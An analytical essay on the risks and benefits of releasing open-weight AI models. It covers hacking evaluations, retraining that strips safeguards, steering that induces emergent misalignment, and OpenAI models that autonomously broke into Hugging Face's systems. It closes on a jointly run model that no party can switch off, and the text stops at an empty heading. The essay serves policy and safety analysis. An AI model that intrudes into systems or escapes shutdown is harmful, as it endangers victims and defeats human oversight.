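- "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts inside the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

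| | GLM-5.2 (open, June 2026) | Kimi K3 (open, July 2026) | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws used to run the attacker's code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | None reported | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

These results compare the models' abilities rather than how much help a criminal could get from them. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The table probably understates the marginal risk, because a weaker open model that always cooperates may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed one that often refuses.

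GLM-5.2 was similarly cooperative. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks that involved the same kind of work without a stated criminal purpose. An attacker who left out the purpose could therefore have gotten help without removing the model's safeguards.

Open models are also cheap to use for this work. Britain's AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two Claude Opus models. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

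By December, an open model had caught up with a model that Anthropic restricts because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach this level. The institute used new simulated networks with stronger security. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on one network, Doing Life, in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 came close to completing. Neither model could break into the hardest network, Zero Energy, though two newer OpenAI models had.

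Both models can sometimes complete the whole attack, but ten attempts are too few to say which is better. Kimi's true success rate on Doing Life could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%, and Mythos 5's from about 3% to 56%.

Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. At a success rate of three in ten, an attacker would spend about $140 per success if failures cost the same. Five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵) if nobody reacted to the failures. In a real company, the first failed attempt might set off an alarm. No human defenders were watching the test networks, and AISI doesn't claim that either model could break into a well-defended one.

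Defenders can use the same open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models in July to help fend off an intrusion attempt. The intruders were OpenAI models acting autonomously, so open models helped defend against closed ones. Bengio and colleagues add that AI can find unknown flaws before criminals do and help replace old, insecure code. But attackers can use the same tools to find flaws, and the researchers consider the overall effect hard to predict.

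The low rating from 2024 therefore no longer fits this threat. Kimi K3.1 Pro adds a real risk for small, badly defended networks because it gives anyone an ability previously available only under supervision. For well-defended networks, the tests provide little evidence either way.

### When each release becomes the next baseline

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on which models it is compared with. Kimi K3 got six steps further into the simulated network than GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, but fell 11.5 steps short of the best closed models. Moonshot could have called the added risk small on either comparison. Once K3 was public, it became the baseline for the next release.

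Small increases in risk can add up to an increase that nobody would have accepted all at once. Suppose a society would refuse any release that raised the yearly chance of a major attack by one percentage point or more. Ten developers then release models in turn, each raising the chance by another 0.2 points. Each release is below the limit, but together they add 2 points, twice the limit.

In November 2025, CAISI judged the open model Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model, though still behind the leading American ones. Three more open models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed within twelve months, and the last of these matched a restricted American model at hacking.

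Kapoor and colleagues let analysts use more than one baseline, but they don't explain how to choose between them. They also acknowledge that their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

The right baseline depends on who is deciding. If an equally capable open model already exists, one developer changes very little by withholding its own. A government that makes rules for all developers affects every release, so it should compare the total risk from those releases with a fixed starting point. It should also count improvements in defence since then, or it will assume that every increase in ability makes models more dangerous.

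Critics can make the opposite mistake by blaming each release for the total. In the example, the tenth developer added only 0.2 of the 2 points. The first open model to reach a new level deserves more scrutiny than those that follow, because its developer can't point to an open equivalent. Moonshot was in that position when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the next developer to reach that level won't be.

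### Sexual images and biological weapons

Sexual images made without consent are the clearest case of real harm from open models. The problem is older than these models. Kapoor and colleagues mention a Telegram bot that used earlier software to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models made it possible to adapt a model to depict a particular person, and people with no technical skill can then use the adapted version.

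Kapoor and colleagues judged this marginal risk considerable. Many popular image models run on a phone or laptop, so there is often no hosting company that could notice the misuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images online, has found that offenders prefer open models for making such images. According to *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, this is because offenders can work offline with little chance of detection. Websites can still remove the images and the models adapted to make them, but the original models will stay in circulation.

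For biological weapons, the possible harm is much greater and the evidence much weaker. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models didn't significantly improve people's access to the necessary information compared with the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

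CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions in July 2026. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models tested, but fewer than other Chinese models. The test measured how readily the model answered and didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but useless answer counted as a failure of the safeguards.

Other results from CAISI are indirect evidence of ability. GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 (90.9%). Open models have therefore probably reached the general level at which, in 2025, companies could no longer rule out that their models would help novices. This is only an inference, because exam questions don't test laboratory skills. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 only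 on cyberattacks, so their results don't cover its abilities in biology.

A developer facing this uncertainty can wait and run more tests, since it can still publish the weights later. Waiting is worthwhile if

chance that the tests find a serious danger × harm avoided > benefits lost by waiting

Suppose that waiting costs users $1 billion in benefits and that there is a 1% chance of finding a danger serious enough to stop the release. Waiting is worthwhile if stopping the release would avoid more than $100 billion of harm. A severe pandemic could easily cost that much, while almost no cyberattack would. This is a good reason to draw a red line at virology before hacking, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. But if an equally dangerous model is already available to download, waiting avoids very little harm.

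### What a few months of delay are worth

Even if open models always catch up, keeping the strongest models closed gives defenders time to prepare. AISI measured this head start by comparing open models with older closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from beginner level to work for people with over ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it performed more like a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

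In July AISI cautioned that these results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, has since come close. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the abilities of today's best closed models will probably be available in open ones during 2027.

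The value of five months depends on how quickly defenders can fix security flaws. If organisations fix 15% of their remaining flaws each month, 52% are left after four months and 32% after seven. If they fix only 5% a month, the figures are 81% and 70%, so the three extra months make little difference. Halving the number of flaws doesn't halve the danger, because an attacker may need only one.

Defenders also need access to the closed model during the head start. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. While such an order applies, a hospital in Britain can't use the model to find its own weaknesses. Defenders without access to the best closed models get comparable tools only when an open model catches up, and attackers get them the same day.

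Preparing for a biological attack takes longer. Possible defences listed by Bengio and colleagues include screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling vaccines. Governments would probably need years to build these up, so a lead of a few months would mostly serve as a warning. Little evidence exists yet on how well such measures would work against attacks that use AI.

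One developer that withholds its weights usually can't delay criminals' access to stronger models for long. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro private, criminals would have had to use weaker open models until another company released a comparable one. The delay would last much longer if all the leading open-weight developers withheld their weights together.

Anthropic has published proposals for regulating open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, finds the company's concerns about cybersecurity credible. But it warns that limits on access may favour large AI companies, of which Anthropic is one, and won't keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers. A delay would hinder those attackers least, since they have skilled staff and other tools. It would do more to hold back people who can't carry out an attack without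 the model's help, who are also the people Hendrycks and colleagues worry about most.

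## Safeguards that stay in a downloaded model

The provider of a closed model can run filters that check every request and answer. An open-weight developer can publish the same filters, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Lasting protection has to come from the weights themselves, or from the developer's decisions about who gets them and when.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this protects an open model. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full text and some without material related to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

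1. A program searched every document for blocked terms, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents passed without further checks.
2. A small language model read the rest and removed those it judged too close to the dangerous subject.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had flagged, between 8% and 9% of all documents.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but no better than chance on one version of the biology test. To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training.

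This attack took two chips 17 hours, or about $136 at $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. They used a harmless stand-in for real weapons research, and even that dataset and its tests had cost their makers over $200,000.

Filtering fails when the attacker supplies the information, since the filtered models could use a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find such a passage could also read it without a model. However, a model with expert knowledge might be better at finding the right passage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has tested this directly in large models. Adding a second safeguard made the filtered models worse at using supplied passages, but no combination withstood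 an attacker who also retrained the model.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Removing toxic text from training data hasn't reliably produced models that resist being made toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory method but not to insult someone.

Developers can go further and train a model to be bad at a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text, which made the model worse at predicting it. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the model up to the level of one trained without filtering. The table shows the results for their largest models, which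 have about 1 billion weights.

| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing documents, then suppressing the subject after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Removing only the medical words | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing documents and suppressing the subject during training | 2.09 million tokens |

The last method was about 20 times harder to undo than document filtering alone, and its advantage grew with the size of the model. But a single data-centre chip could train a model this small on 2 million tokens in about half a minute. Filtering alone also looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical text. A model may pick up a subject's vocabulary and style long before it learns specific facts.

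Partly filtering a model's training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this cut. The remaining half of the text was probably enough to teach gpt-oss most of the same facts.

Filtering takes little computing, which gives commercial developers a reason to do it. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. That share should be smaller for larger models, because the filter reads each document once however many weights the model has. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that most leading developers already do some basic filtering, but warns that removing whole documents can discard a lot of useful text. A strict biology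 filter would make the model less useful to vaccine researchers, but few other customers would notice. The larger financial risk is that a mistake in the filter is discovered only after training, because the developer may then have to train the model again.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied the same idea to hacking, but at a later stage of training. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training. It traced this to security material in the general training text and security tasks among the model's exercises. For the version it planned to publish, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

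The company then compared versions of the model trained with and without the security data. In the company's own test, the model had to use recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel to run its own code. It solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts when trained with the security data, and 81% when trained without it. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

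The removal made only a small difference. The score rose by 57.5 points from K3 to the unfiltered version, and the removal lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from something else, probably better general programming skills, which Moonshot could hardly remove because customers pay for them.

An attacker might make up the difference by trying again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the removal would have cut that chance from about 54% to 43%. Two extra attempts would then raise the released model's score from 81% to about 94%. But some tasks may have become too hard for the model, and more attempts wouldn't help with those.

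The comparison also doesn't show how long the effect would last. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it probably still has whatever K3 learned about security in pre-training. *Deep Ignorance* got its strong results by filtering the pre-training data. Someone with the weights could train the model on their own security exercises, and Moonshot's figures don't show how many it would take to undo the effect.

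Moonshot seems to have given up very little for this safeguard. K3.1 Pro still scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a demanding test of command-line work, according to company figures that Maier reports. Moonshot could also present itself as responsible while seeking cloud partners and preparing to list its shares. It would have had much less reason to make a deeper cut, which would probably have made the model worse at programming.

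### Training a model to resist changes

A developer can also try to make a finished model's safeguards hard to remove. Some methods simulate an attacker's retraining and adjust the weights to make that retraining less effective. Others disrupt the model's internal signals when it handles a dangerous request.

These methods have done much worse in outside tests than in their inventors' own. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report resistance to hostile retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of safeguards, the best lasted only several hundred steps of retraining.

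*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, five of which had extra protection of this sort. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (full and convincing help), and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Under the worst attack, every model scored above 0.74.

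The most successful of the five protected models lowered that worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, it correctly answered only about 18% of the general knowledge questions, compared with 45% for the same model without the protection. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

Some methods help against a less determined attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to a short training run with very little harmful text, one method cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it made almost no difference against the full attack. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but two larger unprotected models, with 32 and 70 billion, were just as easy to change.

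No company would give up more than half of its model's score on general knowledge for a safeguard that a determined attacker can still remove. But developers have a commercial reason to want milder protection, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards. A bank that adapts a model for customer service doesn't want it to start helping with fraud. One method in *TamperBench* reduced the average score for this accidental damage from 0.35 to 0.26 without lowering the model's general knowledge.

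Developers reported little work of this kind in 2025. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of that year's most popular open language models. The developers of six mentioned choosing training data for safety, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Some developers may use these methods without saying so.

### Testing the worst case

If attackers can remove a model's safeguards, testing it with those safeguards intact is not enough. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained dangerous versions of it and measured what they could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed attacker as having skilled staff, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but being unable to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

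The team first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They compared both versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, and also compared the biology version with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It did worse than o3 on hacking tests, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

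OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the release decision:

1. Could an attacker retrain the model to reach the level that OpenAI calls "High"? In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.
2. Would the release significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High". On the second question, about marginal risk, OpenAI found that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most tests, and it released the gpt-oss weights.

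The two questions work better together. If developers asked only the second, small steps by successive developers could add up, as Wallace and colleagues themselves warn. The first question sets a fixed limit that doesn't depend on how many other models are already available.

But the answer to the first question can go out of date. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. An attacker in 2027 will have better tools and can train the model on answers from stronger models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might have got more from the model even in 2025. A cautious developer would therefore want a clear margin below the limit.

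If such a test costs as much as the attack it imitates, it costs at least $1 million. Zhipu spent about $50 million a month on research in the first half of 2026, so a large open-weight developer could afford one. A bad result could cost more than the test, since it might stop the release. OpenAI could take that risk because it earns its money from stronger closed models. A developer that attracts customers through its open models has more reason not to run the test. Of the ten models whose documentation Casper and colleagues read, only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of this kind.

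### Releasing in stages or to fewer people

A developer that is unsure about a model has options between publishing the weights and abandoning it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort models into three zones. Zhipu, under its Z.AI name, produced the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Developers can publish the weights of a "green" model if the risk stays acceptable even after someone strips its safeguards. They release a "yellow" model in stages or only to approved users, and they suspend the release of a "red" one. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't add protection later.

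They cite Zhipu's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Approved security partners tested it first, then more users got access, including through the API. Zhipu published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

A release stage protects people only if the developer is still willing to cancel the next one. Moonshot also sold K3.1 Pro through its API before publishing the weights, but on launch day Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. The deadline left outsiders less than two weeks to find a problem and gave Moonshot a reason not to act on one.

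A commercial developer loses little by waiting a few weeks to release a model's weights, and it can sell access without competition in the meantime. Waiting for months is harder. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and Kimi K3 overtook it in July. If Zhipu had held back the weights for three months, programmers would have had a better open model to build on by the time Zhipu released them.

Approved researchers can study a model through special access or download it under an agreement. Either way, the developer must pay staff to check applicants, and ordinary users cannot run the model privately. Downloading is riskier because a single recipient can make the files public by passing them on.

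Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to share only part of a model. A developer could keep some layers on its own server, but users would have to contact that server for every token, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Running an encrypted model is practical only up to tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a leading model has.

The simplest alternative is to publish weaker models and keep the strongest private, selling access to them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Moonshot would give up a lot by doing the same, because its best model is also its best advertisement for openness.

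Moonshot has adopted a looser rule. According to Maier, the company doesn't want open weights to push hacking ability beyond what closed models can already do, and it says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The rule barely constrains Moonshot while it trails the leaders. It also compares only the models' abilities, not how closely anyone supervises their use.

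Casper and colleagues think private developers have limited incentives to build strong safeguards for open models. The developer pays for the safeguards, while most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise have been harmed. Unless the law requires safeguards from every developer, a competitor can skip them, release sooner and keep more of its model's abilities.

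## The safety arguments for releasing weights

Safeguards for open models are still weak, but releasing weights can also prevent harm. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026, suggests that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety". The companies behind it accept that release carries real risks, but argue that thieves can steal closed models too, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on only a few of them makes any failure more damaging.

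The Open Weights Letter, which Microsoft hosts on its website, started with 25 signatories, including Nvidia and Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software that runs on open models, so they have a financial interest in more releases.

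Researchers have made similar arguments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists three benefits of open models: they distribute power, reduce single points of failure and are easier to study. It also warns that some models could enable serious misuse even with safeguards. In February 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 researchers and practitioners for the Columbia Convening. In its proceedings, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) list 15 possible benefits of openness and point out that different benefits depend on different parts of a model being open.

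### Studying a model from the inside

Safety researchers want to know when and why a model misbehaves. Many study its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. An ordinary API doesn't reveal these.

One problem they study this way is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 50 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt. For every layer, it calculates

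direction = average of (activations for the misaligned answer − activations for the aligned answer)

The direction then helps trace which parts of the model are involved. It could also reflect differences in style or content, so the study doesn't treat it as a direct measure of misalignment.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) changes the activations instead of only reading them:

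new activations = old activations + *α* × steering vector

In Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, this caused broad misalignment. The effect was worst at a moderate *α*. At higher values the misalignment score fell only because the answers stopped making sense. Adding the vector at layers 24 and 25 had almost no effect, which suggests the problem arises earlier in the model.

A developer could have supported both experiments without releasing weights, by giving vetted researchers a way to read and change activations. But it would have had to let outsiders make its model misbehave on purpose and publish the results. Hossain and colleagues retrained 21 models to test how well the models' safeguards lasted. Vetted access would have been less practical for them because every developer would have had to agree. It wouldn't have helped O'Brien and colleagues, who trained new models with and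 without dangerous text. They needed training data, code and computing power more than access to a finished model.

Closed models are also difficult to use for research that doesn't look inside them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems. First, providers change their models. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's results on one test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn both the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Second, a closed product may add hidden instructions, filters or web search to the model, and a researcher can't tell which part produced an answer.

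Providers could solve the first problem by letting researchers choose an exact version and promising to keep it available. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that offered this with reliable assurances. They still consider closed models good enough for some work, such as showing that a model can do something at least once, or generating solutions that researchers can check by other means.

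The research argument supports releasing some capable models much better than it supports releasing every new one. A university group that can run Qwen3.5-27B but nothing larger gains little when Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has more than 100 times as many weights. Some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only in the largest models, but few outside teams have the chips to study those, so developers could realistically vet every such team. This would fit the proposal in *Beyond the Binary* (2026) to base each release on demonstrated safety and context rather than a general preference for open or closed models.

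Research on open models can also help attackers. Kapoor and colleagues list a 2023 study that used open models to develop attacks that also worked on closed ones. Developers of closed models can use such findings to improve their defences, but criminals can also read them.

### More testers, slower repairs

Publishing weights lets anyone test a model, including people the developer wouldn't have thought to invite. Kapoor and colleagues point out that with earlier technologies, wider scrutiny revealed problems that developers had missed, especially when it included people from the groups most likely to be harmed. Bengio and colleagues agree that more testers are more likely to find a flaw, but say this isn't guaranteed.

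After a flaw is found, it still has to be fixed. The provider of a closed model can fix it for all users at once, while people who run an open model have to install the fix themselves. Suppose that each tester has an independent 2% chance of finding a particular flaw. Ten testers chosen by a closed developer have an 18% chance of finding it (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and 100 testers of an open model have an 87% chance. If 30% of the open model's users install the fix, the chance that a given user is protected is about 26% (0.87 × 0.30). That is still higher than the closed model's 18%, but if fewer than about 21% install it, users of the closed model are better protected.

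Real testers often use the same tools and find the same flaws, so 100 of them may add less than this calculation suggests. Announcing a flaw also alerts attackers, which puts users who don't update in more danger. The scrutiny argument therefore depends heavily on how many users update, and Tse and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees they will.

Closed models get some outside scrutiny. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), written by an employee of Reflection, an AI company that signed the Open Weights Letter, says closed developers "grade their own work", which is only partly fair. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. But Anthropic decided which private testers to invite,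 and a researcher who doubts the results can't repeat the tests on the weights.

Weights alone don't allow every kind of scrutiny either. Researchers also need the training text to check whether a model exaggerates the biases in it, or whether a high test score comes from questions the model saw in training. Basdevant and colleagues add that safety depends on the whole product and how people use it. An auditor who has examined the weights of a medical chatbot still doesn't know what instructions the hospital gave it, or whether a doctor checks its advice.

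### A model that defenders can run themselves

The best evidence for the defence argument comes from July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The intrusion left a log of more than 17,000 events.

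Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading models behind commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

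Some later accounts give GLM-5.2 too much credit. The World Economic Forum article says Hugging Face relied on it to "deter the attack", and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) says the company used it to detect the breach. Hugging Face's own account credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis. The first warning came from a monitoring system that also uses language models, but the company doesn't name them. The case shows that an open model can speed up an investigation, but not that one stopped the intruder.

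Hugging Face also says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Vetted access could have kept its requests from being blocked, and OpenAI (2026) has since added Hugging Face to its programme for approved defenders. But a company has to apply before it needs help, and it still has to send its logs to the provider. It can keep them private only by running a model on its own machines, so Hugging Face advises defenders to have one tested and ready before an attack.

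Few smaller organisations own enough chips to follow this advice. The others could rent them for a short time, which would cost roughly £7,500 a week based on RUSI's monthly estimate. The logs would then be on a rented machine, but the model's developer still wouldn't see them.

The lack of restrictions that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face also makes it useful to criminals. Defenders have one advantage, because they can give a model full access to their own logs and code, while an intruder has to discover how the system works. That advantage does little to help an organisation that has nobody to run the model or act on what it finds.

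### How far release spreads power

Some people see control of AI by a few companies or states as a danger in itself. A company with the only capable models could decide which topics they cover, who may use them and at what price. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models spread this control, because downstream developers can change a model's behaviour to suit their own users.

The World Economic Forum article supports this concern with a 2025 estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handled about 88% of American companies' production use of AI through APIs. Open models have since gained share quickly on Vercel's service, so the three providers' share has probably fallen, though Vercel's customers aren't typical of all companies. The estimate also leaves out models that companies run on their own machines.

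Releasing weights does much less to reduce the concentration of chips and computing power. Basdevant and colleagues note that adapting a large model to a specialised field can require a large investment in chips, and Kapoor and colleagues don't expect open models to make the chip market less concentrated. If two organisations have the same model, but one has enough chips to run 100,000 copies and the other can run only 100, the first can do a thousand times as much work. The signatories of the Open Weights Letter seem to recognise this problem, since they ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. The signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which control much of the supply.

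Whoever can afford to train the next model also keeps control over it. As the World Economic Forum article acknowledges, most of the leading open models are Chinese. A European hospital that downloads one can keep using it no matter what its developer or the Chinese government decides. But if the hospital wants a better version, it may have to choose from a few Chinese and American developers.

Open weights are therefore a useful check on a company that tries to overcharge its customers or impose its views on them. They are a weaker check on a company or state that uses its own best model to gain power, since that model may be months ahead of any open one.

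### When a supplier switches off

Customers of a closed model can lose access to it within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to bar foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on its own staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. It described Fable 5 as a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

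Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June, and that Anthropic restored general access to Fable about a week later. A hospital abroad that had built its software around Fable would have lost it for over two weeks, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

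They could also have protected themselves by having a second closed supplier. Anthropic's other models stayed available, as did its competitors'. If two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both are unavailable at the same time only 0.01% of the time. For a customer who can switch immediately, this reduces expected downtime from more than three and a half days a year to under an hour.

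But a government order might affect several suppliers at once. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt essentially all new releases of leading models. In that case, an open model on the customer's own machines is a better backup. It only has to be good enough to keep essential services running, so this argument doesn't require developers to release every frontier model.

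If thousands of products use the same open base model, they may all inherit the same flaw, and Tse and colleagues warn that this could make many of them fail together. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to reduce this danger, because developers customise them more and their behaviour becomes more varied. Both could be right about different flaws. For example, fine-tuning might change how a model answers legal questions but leave a weakness from its original training intact. Downloading a model protects users from losing their supplier, but they need a substantially different second model to protect them from a shared defect.

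### What each argument requires

Some of these arguments depend on access to more than the weights, and others might hold even if nobody could download the model. The last column of the table describes a jointly owned model of the kind Pluralis proposes, with public training data and code but weights that nobody can extract.

| Argument | What weights alone allow | What training data and code add | What a jointly owned, undownloadable model allows |
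|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Studying and changing the model's internals, repeating tests on a fixed version | Tracing behaviour to its source, repeating the training | Studying the data and training methods, but not the finished model's internals |
| Scrutiny | Testing the model without the provider's filters | Checking for biased text and leaked test questions | Auditing the data, and testing answers through the network |
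| Defence | Private use that no provider can block | Little for everyday use | Use under the network's rules, but with less privacy |
| Power | Changing the model's behaviour, choosing between hosts | Help with building a competing model | Shared decisions and income, if ownership stays spread out |
| Resilience | Continued use after the developer withdraws | The means to rebuild or replace the model | Continued use if one member leaves, but not if the network closes |

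Research benefits most from data and code. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is never enough for studying internal mechanisms, and even open weights are only sometimes enough. Basdevant and colleagues describe how EleutherAI published 154 versions of each of its 16 Pythia models, saved at different points in training, along with tools for reconstructing the order of the training text. Researchers can use these to find out when a model picked up a behaviour and what text it had just been trained on, which they can't learn from the final weights.

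A jointly owned model comes closest to meeting the power argument. Its members could share the income and vote on how the model behaves, which users of a model like Kimi can't do before its release. But if votes were proportional to computing power, whoever owns the most chips would have the most influence. Defenders would gain the least, because their requests would pass through other members' machines. Hugging Face could have used such a network to read its attack logs only if the members' rules allowed it, and would have risked exposing its stolen credentials to other members.

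## Stopping a model that no single party controls

If a jointly owned model can keep working after any one member leaves, no single member can shut it down. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the core risk of Protocol Learning, which Long's own company is developing. A few people can cut the power to a company's servers if its model turns out to be dangerous, but a model run by thousands of paid participants keeps running as long as the machines still in the network can together hold all of it.

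### Why participants might not leave

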